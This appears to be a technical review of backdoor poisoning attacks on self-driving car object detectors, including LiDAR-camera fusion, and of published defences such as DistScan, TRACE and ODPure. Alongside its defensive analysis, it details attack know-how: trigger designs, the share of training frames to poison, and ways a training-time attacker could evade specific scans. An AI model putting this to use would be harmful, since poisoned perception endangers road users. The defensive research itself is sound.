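A simplified detector that adds up evidence for a car shows the difference between a broken sensor and a poisoned model. Suppose the LiDAR data adds 3, the camera data adds 3 and a fixed offset subtracts 2, for a total of 4. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a total s, turns this into a probability of 98%. If the LiDAR fails and adds nothing, the total is 1 and the probability is 73%, so the detector still finds the car using the camera data. But poisoned training can give a LiDAR trigger a large negative weight. If the trigger adds −8 to the original total of 4, the new total is −4 and the probability is 2%, even though the camera data still adds 3.

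Adding a second sensor to protect against random faults doesn't necessarily protect against poisoning. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one car in 100, and their failures are independent, they both miss the same car once in 10,000 cases. Glare that blinds a camera has little effect on a LiDAR, so independence may be a fair assumption for that fault. An altered annotation, however, changes how the model uses both sensors at once. The attacker also chooses which car carries the trigger, so a low average failure rate over many kilometres of driving doesn't show that the model will detect that car.

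The second sensor could still make the attack harder. In the example, the trigger has to outweigh evidence from two sensors, which might require poisoning more frames than outweighing evidence from one.

### A LiDAR trigger with clean camera images

The fusion experiment in *MOBA* tests both arguments. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the fusion model MVX-Net on KITTI data with 15% of the frames poisoned. In those frames, they inserted the simulated plate into the LiDAR scans and resized the cars' boxes, but left the camera images unchanged. They tested the model on their own recordings of a car with the real plate. The plate was visible to the camera, but only as an ordinary sticker that had never appeared in the camera images of the poisoned frames.

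| Attack on MVX-Net | ASR | mAP on triggered recordings | Successes, if there were 49 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 95.91% | 4.80% | 47 |
| MOBA without simulated intensity | 81.63% | 2.80% | 40 |
| MOBA without distance scaling | 79.59% | 26.41% | 39 |
| BadFusion, modified | 63.26% | 12.15% | 31 |

MOBA's attack success rate of 95.91% is slightly higher than the 90% to 94% it reached on the three LiDAR-only detectors. At this poisoning rate, the clean camera images gave no visible protection against the resizing attack.

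All four rates, like many of MOBA's LiDAR-only rates, match multiples of 1/49 to within rounding, which suggests about 49 cases each. If so, and if the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for MOBA's rate on the fusion model is roughly 86% to 99%. That is too wide to show that the fusion model was easier to attack than the LiDAR-only ones.

The 63.26% for BadFusion comes from a modified version of the attack. For this comparison, the researchers gave it the same sticker-like plate as MOBA and also embedded a LiDAR trigger in the point cloud, so the figure can't show how well a camera trigger works on a real car or whether a LiDAR trigger works better. With its own plain patch, inserted digitally, BadFusion reached 95% on MVX-Net. So on this one model, a trigger in either sensor succeeded about 95% of the time while the training data from the other sensor stayed clean. This is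 good evidence that a second sensor can't override the first, although only the LiDAR trigger was tested physically.

The fusion result is less well controlled than the LiDAR-only results. On the LiDAR-only detectors, the rival attacks left mAP above 70%, so neither the plate nor the new sensors prevented detection. Every mAP in the table for MVX-Net, the fusion model, is below 27%, so part of the damage could come from the new camera and LiDAR. The researchers also recorded the car without the plate, but they do not report running an unpoisoned MVX-Net on both sets of recordings, which would separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the new sensors.

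MVX-Net is also a fairly easy target for a LiDAR trigger, because it builds its detections on LiDAR points and uses the image only to add detail to those points. A model that can propose objects from the image alone might resist the trigger better.

### Fewer successes with fewer poisoned frames

The appendix to *MOBA* has the best available evidence on whether an attacker has to poison more frames when a detector fuses sensors. MVX-Net extends VoxelNet, so comparing the two is the closest these experiments come to testing one detector with and without a camera.

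| Goal and share of training data poisoned | VoxelNet, LiDAR only | MVX-Net, LiDAR and camera |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, 5% | 70% | 65% |
| Resizing, 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Resizing, 15% | 93.87% | 95.91% |
| Disappearance | 95.33% | 58.33% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, or about 371 of KITTI's 3,712 training frames, the attack success rate (ASR) was 21 points lower on MVX-Net, the fusion model, than on VoxelNet. If each rate covers about 49 independent cases, the choice of test cases is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the gap was only 5 points at 5% poisoning, and at 15% MVX-Net had the higher ASR. A steady protective effect would not produce that pattern. Chaturvedi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance in training may explain part of it. If these rates are reliable, an attacker needs to poison between 371 and 557 frames to reach 90% ASR on MVX-Net, at most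 50% more than on VoxelNet.

The difference is larger for disappearance, at 37 points. These two rates are not multiples of 1/49, so the number of cases is even less certain. The 58.33% rate would fit 28 successes out of 48, which gives an interval of about 44% to 71%. But the attack lowered the fusion model's mAP on triggered recordings by 99.77%. In about four cases out of ten, the model apparently still output a box for the car, but almost never an accurate one.

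However, fusion doesn't reliably prevent disappearance. BadFusion relocated boxes to poison the same model, MVX-Net, and reported disappearance rates of about 90% or more, although its mAP scores make those rates doubtful. It is still unclear whether the camera data protected MVX-Net from MOBA or whether deleting boxes was a poor way to poison this model.

### When each sensor has its own detector

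A system can also run a complete detector on each sensor's data and combine the finished boxes. The names for these designs vary. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu et al., 2021) distinguishes feature-level fusion from two designs that use finished results. In a cascade, one sensor's detections guide the processing of another sensor's data. In integrated semantic fusion, each sensor has its own perception software and the system merges the outputs, for instance while tracking objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) calls merging separate outputs "late fusion" and gives a typical rule, which projects the LiDAR box into the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap enough.

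A system described as "late fusion" doesn't necessarily have independent detectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for a network that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders. If such a network is trained as a whole on one annotation per object, it has the same weakness as MVX-Net. A tester should check whether the sensors share a training objective.

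When the LiDAR and camera detectors are trained separately, a trigger that appears only in the LiDAR scans can backdoor only the LiDAR detector. Suppose an attacker adds such a trigger and deletes the boxes for the matching cars, and the developer trains both detectors on the remaining annotations. The LiDAR detector can learn to miss cars with the trigger. The camera detector also trains on cars without boxes, but it has no trigger to learn because nothing in the images distinguishes those cars from others. It may become less confident about cars in general, which an ordinary accuracy test could reveal.

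Whether this protects the vehicle depends on the rule for combining the outputs. Suppose the poisoned LiDAR detector misses 95% of triggered cars, the clean camera detector misses 5%, and their errors are independent. A system that keeps every object reported by either detector then misses about 4.8% of these cars, while one that keeps only objects reported by both misses about 95.3%. The effect is reversed for phantom objects. The table lists the expected results when a trigger affects one sensor. Only the results for object disappearance under joint feature fusion are based on experiments, and the rest are inferred.

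| Design | Disappearance attack | Appearance attack |
|---|---|---|
| Joint feature fusion | Can succeed, as on MVX-Net | No test in the fusion studies discussed here |
| Keep objects that either detector reports | Mostly stopped | Succeeds |
| Keep only objects that both detectors report | Succeeds | Mostly stopped |
| Cascade in which camera detections select the LiDAR data | Succeeds through either stage | A phantom from the camera may fail for lack of LiDAR points |

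The effect of fusion on resizing and misclassification attacks is harder to judge, because both detectors report an object but disagree about its size or class. A system that takes size and distance from the LiDAR, because it measures them more precisely, would use MOBA's altered box. If the LiDAR detector reports a car and the camera detector reports a pedestrian, as a successful Mirage attack would cause, the result depends on which class the system prefers. In both cases, the software can at least act on the disagreement.

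A trigger visible to both sensors removes much of this protection. The cargo bag on a car roof in the 2022 LiDAR attack would also appear in a camera image. An attacker who supplies synchronised recordings of such cars, with their bounding boxes left out, could train two separate detectors to miss them. The attacker does not need to design a matching pair of triggers, because one physical object changes both recordings.

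Training the camera and LiDAR detectors on separately sourced data would make this attack harder, because one poisoned dataset would reach only one detector. The detectors would need different recordings and annotators, and preferably pretrained weights from different suppliers. Different annotators alone would not stop the outside attacker that Parsons and Li assume, whose poisoned scenes have correct labels. If both datasets come from vehicles driving the same streets, an object left beside the road could still appear in both.

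None of the backdoor studies discussed here tested output-level fusion. An informative test would poison the data for one detector, then both, and measure the error after the system combines their boxes.

### What attacks on honestly trained models suggest

Most security research on fusion concerns inference-time attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the sensor data fed to a model that was trained without tampering. These studies are only an analogy for backdoors, because no one has trained the model to let the manipulated data outweigh the clean data.

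Hallyburton and colleagues studied LiDAR spoofing, in which an attacker uses a laser to create false points. They tested three LiDAR-only systems and five that combine a camera with LiDAR. When they placed the points without regard to the camera image, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on some of the fusion systems. They then placed the points within the volume formed by extending a real car's outline away from the camera. Points anywhere in that volume are consistent with a single camera image. All eight systems were vulnerable to this version of the attack.

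Fusion protected the unpoisoned models as long as the two sensors' data conflicted. Poisoning a jointly trained model can remove that protection even while the data still conflict, because the model learns during training what to output in that case. The spoofing results are therefore more relevant to systems that compare separately trained detectors or check the sensors against each other outside the poisoned model.

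Hallyburton and colleagues describe LIFE, a check that compares camera and LiDAR detections and also compares image features with the raw LiDAR data. A similar check could catch a backdoor that hides a car, because a clean camera detector would detect the car that the fusion model misses.

Small changes in box size are harder to catch. If a box keeps its centre but shrinks to a fraction s of its proper width and height in the image, its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box is s². A check that requires an IoU of 0.5 would therefore accept a box up to 29% too narrow and too short. Comparing the box with the LiDAR points would be stricter, because some of the car's points would fall outside the smaller box.

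The direction in which a backdoor moves a box also affects which checks can detect it. If the box moves straight towards the camera, its centre stays at the same place in the image, so comparing centres would miss the shift. But a box of unchanged size at half the distance looks about twice as wide and twice as high. Its overlap with the correct box, measured as intersection over union, is then only about a quarter, which a check with a threshold of 0.5 would flag.

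A check must also not be poisoned itself. A learned check trained on the same poisoned annotations could inherit the error, but a fixed geometric rule avoids this because it has no training data. With only two sensors, a disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong. If the LiDAR detector is poisoned, software that always discards the camera when the two disagree would let the attack succeed.

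### Designs without a published backdoor test

Many recent systems convert each sensor's features into a shared overhead map, called a bird's-eye view, and combine them there. A brief search found no published backdoor test on this kind of fusion, though one may exist. BadFusion's results may not carry over, because a bird's-eye-view model that transfers features from the whole image would lack the sparse lookups that weakened older camera triggers. A camera trigger might therefore be easier to implant.

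The search found none for camera-radar fusion either. Zhou and colleagues tested five such models with inference-time disturbances, eight for the camera and three for the radar. Image disturbances such as blurring severely reduced accuracy in both object detection and depth estimation. The radar disturbances had smaller effects, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' heavy use of detailed camera features and to the filtering and weighting of sparse radar data.

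By analogy, clean radar data may do little to correct a camera backdoor if the model hardly uses radar. The results don't show that a radar trigger would fail, because poisoned training could increase the weight the model gives to a radar pattern that a model trained on clean data would ignore.

The wider literature has similar gaps. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on attacks against vehicle perception and found that few examined fusion, although manufacturers rely on it for redundancy.

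### Sensors on other vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles extend fusion by sending each other point clouds, feature maps or finished detections. This can help a vehicle detect a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors. But *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) notes that these systems inherently trust outside data, so a malicious participant can supply false data.

Sharing feature maps causes a further problem when vehicles run different models. In *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (2022), a pretrained cooperative detector missed many objects when it received features from unfamiliar models. The paper's remedy is domain adaptation, an extra training step that makes the incoming features resemble the vehicle's own.

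In BadMDA (2025), as Parsons and Li describe it, a malicious vehicle shares crafted feature maps while the victim's model adapts to them, which implants a disappearance backdoor. The attacker doesn't have to alter annotations, but must join the network and have access to the victim's architecture and internal features. Parsons and Li consider that access unrealistic for mainstream driving systems. It may be easier to get in cooperative systems, where vehicles have to exchange internal features anyway.

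Other attacks have names that suggest poisoned training but do not alter the training data. HetPoison, from *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), fabricates the features that one vehicle sends to another during use. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a physical object that produces different LiDAR returns from different angles. The vehicles then disagree about the object, and a defence that looks for disagreement may exclude an honest vehicle.

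Checks between vehicles can still help. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) proposes comparing maps of occupied space from several vehicles to find contradictions in the shared data. For a backdoor, though, the number of vehicles matters less than whether they share a model. If every vehicle runs the same poisoned detector, merging their detections can't restore a car that they all miss. However, a plate on the rear window would be out of view of a vehicle approaching from the front, so that vehicle could still report the car.

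### The attacker's costs, item by item

The table compares attacks on feature-level fusion with attacks on single-sensor detectors. It leaves out output-level fusion because there are no measurements to compare.

| Cost | What the fusion experiments required | Has fusion been shown to raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to alter | One: the LiDAR for MOBA, the camera for BadFusion | No |
| Annotations to edit | One 3D box per poisoned car | No |
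| Frames to poison | Up to 50% more for a 90% resizing ASR, by comparison with VoxelNet | Possibly, in one experiment |
| Knowledge of the model | No access to the victim's model, but BadFusion's trigger was designed for fusion | Partly, for camera triggers |
| Physical trigger | The same plate for MOBA; no physical test of the original BadFusion | No for LiDAR, unknown for cameras |

The best evidence that fusion makes attacks harder comes from the design of camera triggers. None of the older attacks that Chaturvedi and colleagues tested worked on all three fusion models, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target model combines its sensor data can't rely on an ordinary camera trigger. But BadFusion's plain patch worked on all three, so the extra work is mainly research, and an attacker who reuses the published idea avoids most of it.

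Whether fusion forces an attacker to poison more frames is the question that further experiments could settle most directly. Researchers could train a camera-only, a LiDAR-only and a fusion model on the same poisoned recordings at several poisoning rates, repeating each training run several times. For an attacker who publishes a whole dataset, altering 557 frames instead of 371 takes little extra effort. The extra frames would be a greater obstacle for someone who contributes only a few recordings or has to place real objects in front of a company's vehicles.

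## Detecting and removing backdoors in object detectors

Developers can't rely on a second sensor to correct a poisoned model, so they need ways to find a backdoor or stop it from working. Researchers have published many defences for image classifiers but few for detectors. Some defences scan a model before deployment, and others check each image while the model is in use.

### Why classifier defences fall short

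Many classifier defences depend on each image having exactly one label. In trigger reconstruction, for example, the defender searches once per label for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, its patch is probably close to an attacker's trigger.

For a detector, the defender also has to consider which boxes the attack affects and whether it moves them, as *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024; not the team behind *Attacking by Aligning*) explains. With COCO's 80 classes, there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 ways to turn one class into another, and the patch could go anywhere in the image. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier reconstruction methods assume the trigger affects every object equally, and instead weights each box according to how vulnerable it is.

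Disappearance attacks also make it harder to use runtime defences that disturb an image and measure how the predicted label changes, because a detector that misses a pedestrian returns no label for that person. The missing box isn't suspicious in itself, since the number of boxes also varies between ordinary images.

Chan and colleagues tried two defences designed for classifiers on their backdoored detectors. They adapted STRIP, which also failed on segmentation models, by averaging its uncertainty score over all boxes. When they set it to reject 5% of clean images, it let through at least 30% of triggered ones. The other defence, one-pixel signature, correctly classified only 17 of 30 models as clean or backdoored. Half of the models had a backdoor, so guessing would have got about 15 right.

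### Detector Cleanse

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues therefore proposed their own runtime check, Detector Cleanse. For each detected box, it blends in pieces of 100 clean objects, one at a time, and averages the entropy of the resulting class scores. Entropy is low when one class dominates and high when several classes have similar scores. If a trigger has created a phantom person, the "person" score stays high whatever is blended in, so the average entropy is unusually low. In a disappearance attack, the trigger weakens the true class, so the average is unusually high. Detector Cleanse flags an image if any box's average entropy falls outside the normal range, which the defender estimates from clean objects.

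The check works without the model's weights, but it needs a box to examine, so it may have nothing to test if the trigger removes a pedestrian's box completely. It is also slow, since a street image with 20 boxes requires 2,000 blended versions.

Chan and colleagues tested the check on 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC images with Faster R-CNN. At the middle of three settings, its accuracy was between 83% and 91%, depending on the attack. For the disappearance attack, they report an accuracy of 87.3%, with 7.7% of triggered images missed and 5.0% of clean images flagged. These three figures add up to 100%, which makes sense only if both error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. In that case, the check missed about 15% of the triggered images and flagged 10% of the clean ones.

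Later tests were less favourable. The umbrella backdoor in *CIS-BA* mostly evaded Detector Cleanse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, measured average AUC scores of 0.63 to 0.66, against 0.5 for guessing. (They are not the BadSeg group.)

TRACE checks images while the detector is in use, as does the method that Zeng, Duan and colleagues introduced in *ODPure* in September 2026. ODSCAN and DistScan scan models before deployment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced DistScan in August 2026 in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. The table lists what a developer needs for each method.

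| Method | Access to the model | Other material | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Weights | A few clean images | A trigger search for each suspicious pair of classes |
| DistScan | Predictions before duplicate boxes are removed | Clean images and the class counts of the training data | One run per clean image |
| TRACE | Final boxes and confidences | Public pictures of backgrounds and objects | 80 extra runs for every image in use |
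| ODPure | Final boxes and confidences | A pretrained image-restoration model | 45 restorations and runs, or about 15 seconds, for every image in use |

### ODSCAN: reconstructing the trigger

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on backdoors, describes how ODSCAN narrows the search for a trigger to make it manageable. ODSCAN first runs the model on a few clean images and picks the pairs of classes most likely to be part of an attack, such as pedestrians that turn into cars. For each pair, it places a patch on an object and repeatedly adjusts the patch to raise the score of the target class. If a patch reliably changes the class, the model is suspect. Without the first step, making 30 adjustments for each of COCO's 6,320 class pairs would take about 190,000 adjustments for a single patch position.

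ODSCAN searches only for patch triggers, on the grounds that other triggers are hard to produce in the physical world. The umbrella backdoor, for example, has no patch for the search to recover. The TrojAI report also warns that a reconstruction method misses a backdoor if it can't recover the trigger's exact form. The instructions for ODSCAN's released code mention saved triggers for misclassification and appearance, so a developer worried about missed pedestrians should first check that the tool also searches for disappearance triggers.

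The programme evaluated ODSCAN on 594 models from its competitions, 290 of which had a backdoor. In a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, ODSCAN recovered no meaningful trigger and classified every model as clean, even when they raised the number of adjustments from 30 to 100. They say it failed partly because it searches for a patch of one solid colour, while an attacker can use a pattern such as a chessboard. The other reason they give is that it is designed for triggers that turn one particular class into another, which was not how the attacks in their main test worked.

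Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and their result doesn't rule out that ODSCAN works on plain patches. But an attacker who knows what ODSCAN searches for could choose a different trigger.

### Detector Collapse: attacks on the whole scene

The main test by Wang and colleagues used three backdoors that affect every object in view. Two come from Detector Collapse, a 2024 attack whose trigger works anywhere in the image. In the SPONGE version, the trigger makes the detector report false objects all over the image, and in the BLINDING version, it makes the detector stop finding objects. The third backdoor was *BadDet*'s global misclassification attack.

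A vehicle's software might detect that every object has vanished at once, but by then it has lost track of what is on the road. The effect is also hard to scan for, because SPONGE has no fixed target class and the other two attacks have no particular victim class. This leaves few suspicious pairs of victim and target classes for ODSCAN to find.

Wang and colleagues also tested MIA, the method from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024). It works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN and looks for disagreement between the stages. Detector Collapse corrupts both classification and box prediction, which can remove that disagreement.

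### DistScan: counting predictions before duplicate removal

A detector usually predicts many overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest confidence and removes its duplicates. DistScan examines the predictions before suppression, including very weak ones. In a clean model, the mix of classes in these predictions should resemble the mix in the training data. Training on poisoned data pushes the model towards some classes or away from others, and Wang and colleagues found that this shift remains when no trigger is present.

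To measure the shift, DistScan runs the model on clean images and calculates each class's share of the predictions, P. It compares these with the training shares, R, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ R ln(R/M), where M is the average of P and R and the sums are over the classes. The divergence is 0 when P and R are identical.

Suppose 70% of the training objects are cars, 20% pedestrians and 10% cyclists. If a model's early predictions are 68%, 21% and 11%, the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.0003. If the predictions are 50%, 42% and 8%, it is about 0.029. DistScan flags the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

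Wang and colleagues trained 288 models, 18 for each combination of attack (or no attack), dataset and detector. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected, first on VOC and then on COCO.

| Attack | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN | ODSCAN, both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 100, 100 | 94, 83 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| BLINDING | 100, 100 | 100, 89 | 78, 56 | 0, 0 |
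| Global misclassification | 100, 83 | 83, 100 | 89, 83 | 0, 0 |

DistScan raised only one false alarm, on a clean YOLOv5 model. In the global misclassification test, MIA wrongly flagged 17% of clean models on VOC and 67% on COCO. On SPONGE, MIA's AUC was 0.00, so it ranked every backdoored model as less suspicious than every clean one.

These results support the claim that ODSCAN and MIA don't generalise to attacks on the whole scene, but they are weaker evidence of how DistScan would perform for a developer. The researchers chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they used to report results. A developer with one suspect model can't do that and would need several clean models of the same design to set a threshold, an approach the researchers also tried. Each setting also had only 18 clean models, so finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm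 rate of up to about 15%.

DistScan's accuracy also depended on other settings. It ignores predictions with a confidence below 0.0005, and doubling this threshold reduced accuracy on Faster R-CNN with COCO from 95% to 68%. Faster R-CNN also required images cropped to a single object, ten per class, because full scenes reduced accuracy by a similar amount. A developer adapting DistScan to another detector would have to find suitable settings again.

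The main test also left out the most selective backdoors, because it included only attacks that reduced mAP on triggered images to below 5%. A backdoor that hides only pedestrians in COCO barely changes mAP, so it would have been excluded. A further test on 360 models covered *BadDet*'s other three attacks and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. In that test, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN.

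The method depends on trustworthy class counts. A malicious supplier who provides both the model and the counts can adjust the counts to match the model. A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset has a similar problem, because the labels already include the attacker's changes. Harmless choices, such as showing the model extra cyclists during training, could also shift the predictions and cause a false alarm.

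Wang and colleagues assume the attacker controls training, but their main experiments don't test an attacker who tries to keep the class mix normal. Such an attacker could penalise shifts in the class mix during training, so the detection rates apply only to attackers who don't expect this scan.

### TRACE: new backgrounds and a pasted stop sign

TRACE examines individual images, with one test for phantom objects and another for hidden ones. The first works because detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it. TRACE faintly blends 30 different backgrounds into the image and measures how much the confidence of each box varies. The confidence usually fluctuates for a real object, but it stays steady for a phantom that depends only on the trigger.

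Some real objects are also steady, such as stop signs, which have such a standard shape and colour that the detector recognises them against almost any background. TRACE therefore compares steady objects with a reference picture of their class and ignores those that look similar enough.

TRACE's second test looks for hidden objects by pasting the stop sign at random positions in 50 copies of the image. In a clean image, the detector finds the sign almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply. When the sign covers the trigger, that confidence recovers and the hidden objects may reappear. This test avoids the main weakness of Detector Cleanse because it doesn't need the detector to draw a box around the missing pedestrian.

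Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 backdoored models covering seven attacks, using YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR. Its average AUC for each combination of detector and dataset was between 0.82 and 0.91. On the disappearance version of Detector Collapse, a whole-scene attack, TRACE reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. So not every earlier defence fails on whole-scene attacks, since Wang and colleagues compared DistScan only with ODSCAN and MIA. TRACE did less well when the trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85.

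Zhang and colleagues report AUC and F1 scores, which combine missed triggers and false alarms, but a check that scores well can still raise frequent false alarms in practice. A check that catches 90% of triggered images and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones has an F1 score of 0.90 on a test set with equal numbers of both, about as good as TRACE's best averages. A car's camera might record 30 images per second, nearly all of them clean, so the same check would raise about three false alarms every second. Requiring several suspicious images in a row would help only if the errors did not repeat from one frame to the next.

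The 80 extra runs also make TRACE slow. If a detector takes 20 milliseconds per image, they would add 1.6 seconds, which is too long for a braking decision. TRACE is better suited to recorded images.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows how TRACE works and trains the model to behave similarly on clean and triggered images. They conclude that TRACE resists this attacker because evading it weakens the backdoor, but their results for disappearance attacks don't support such a strong conclusion. With a weak penalty for detectable behaviour, the backdoor's ASR was 89% and TRACE's AUC was 0.85. With a penalty ten times as strong, the ASR was still 75%, but the AUC fell to 0.58, little better than guessing. Only someone who controls training, such as the supplier of a finished model, can carry out this attack.

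### ODPure: combining 45 restored copies

Flagging an image still leaves the vehicle without a reliable detection. ODPure tries to provide one by weakening the trigger. It makes 45 copies of the image by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. A generative image model then restores each copy, and the detector runs on all of them. ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together, discards groups with too few members and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group.

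The method relies on triggers responding less consistently to image changes than real objects do. Blur may destroy a trigger that survives a change in contrast, while a real car usually remains recognisable after either. The method keeps a group only if it has at least about ten boxes, so a trigger has to work in roughly 36 of the 45 copies to hide a pedestrian.

Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, using the VOC and COCO datasets. They also tried two triggers meant to resist it, a white patch and a picture of a Poké Ball. Each cell shows the range of attack success rates (ASRs), in percent, over the four combinations of detector and dataset.

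| Attack | Chessboard, no defence | Chessboard, ODPure | White patch, ODPure | Poké Ball, ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 88–95 | 2–17 | 53–73 | 20–46 |
| Disappearance | 69–100 | 19–28 | 24–56 | 18–35 |
| Appearance | 65–100 | 0 | 37–57 | 7–29 |

ODPure removed all the phantom objects that the chessboard trigger created, but the same pattern still hid about a fifth to a quarter of its targets. Trigger size may partly explain the difference, since the pattern was 15 pixels wide in the appearance attack and 29 in the disappearance attack.

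The white patch was much harder to remove, probably because blur and noise do little to a plain area. According to the main text, ODPure still reduced the ASR by more than 60% for this trigger, but in the detailed results the relative reduction was between 22% and 56%. These attackers changed only the trigger's pattern. An attacker who controls training could also try to make the backdoor survive restoration, which would be a harder test.

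ODPure does not flag images, so its equivalent of a false alarm is a loss of normal accuracy. For the misclassification attack on YOLOv5 with COCO, it raised mAP on triggered images from 0.4% to 52.0%, close to the clean score of 52.8%. ZIP, a cleaning method designed for classifiers, reached only 30.6%, although it lowered the ASR almost as far. A classifier may tolerate losing fine detail that a detector needs to find small objects and draw accurate boxes. For the disappearance attack, mAP is a poor measure of recovery because it was already within two points of the clean score without ODPure.

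ODPure takes 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover more than 200 m. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it for offline audits and for cleaning datasets, where the delay matters less. Checking 1,000 images would take just over four hours. A single copy with the most effective blur needed a small fraction of the computation and left an ASR of 30% for disappearance attacks on COCO, compared with 25% for all 45 copies. But the researchers chose that blur after seeing how corruptions affected the trigger, and a defender wouldn't know which corruption to use.

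### Physical triggers, LiDAR and fusion

The TRACE, DistScan and ODPure experiments included no photographs of a printed or painted trigger. TRACE came closest by testing combinations of ordinary objects, which appear in real photographs. Zeng and colleagues inserted the Poké Ball trigger digitally and made it partly transparent, although they call it a physical-world trigger.

All the results come from camera detectors. DistScan might be the easiest to adapt to LiDAR, since many LiDAR detectors also remove duplicate boxes. But it compares only class counts, so it could easily miss MOBA's resizing attack, which leaves a car labelled as a car. A road dataset with three classes would also give it fewer counts to compare than COCO, which has 80 classes.

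TRACE and ODPure change only the image. If a fusion model responds to a trigger in the LiDAR data, all 45 of ODPure's image copies would be paired with the same triggered scan, and the vote could still produce the same error. Comparing the fusion model's output with that of a separately trained camera detector is a more direct check.

### What a clean scan allows a developer to claim

A clean scan result can lower the probability that a model has a backdoor only for the kinds of attack the scan can detect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scan catches 90 of them without flagging any clean model. The other 10 pass along with the 9,900 clean models, so a passing model's chance of having a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the scan catches none, as happened with ODSCAN in the whole-scene tests, all 10,000 models pass and the chance stays at 1%.

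A normal DistScan result means that the model's early predictions had a similar class mix to those of clean models with the same design. In published tests on two camera detectors, the scan detected most whole-scene backdoors. A normal result does not show that the model is free of backdoors, or that it is safe against an attacker who prepared for the scan. The result also applies only to the scanned weights, so the model needs a new scan after an update or further training.

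An alarm doesn't prove that a model is backdoored either. If the same scan also flagged 5% of clean models, it would flag 495 clean models and 90 backdoored ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. The developer should look for a harmless cause, such as unusual class weights, and run a second method that relies on a different signal. None of the four methods repairs the model, and fine-tuning on clean data left *BadDet*'s appearance and disappearance backdoors largely working. If the developer still suspects a backdoor, retraining from trusted weights and data is safer than trying to remove it.

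Developers can also measure how well a scan works on their own system. They can train several isolated copies of the detector with known test backdoors, including one that hides only pedestrians, and several copies without backdoors. Someone who doesn't know which copies have backdoors then runs the scan. This would give detection and false-alarm rates for the developer's own detector and classes, whereas the published rates are for COCO and VOC.
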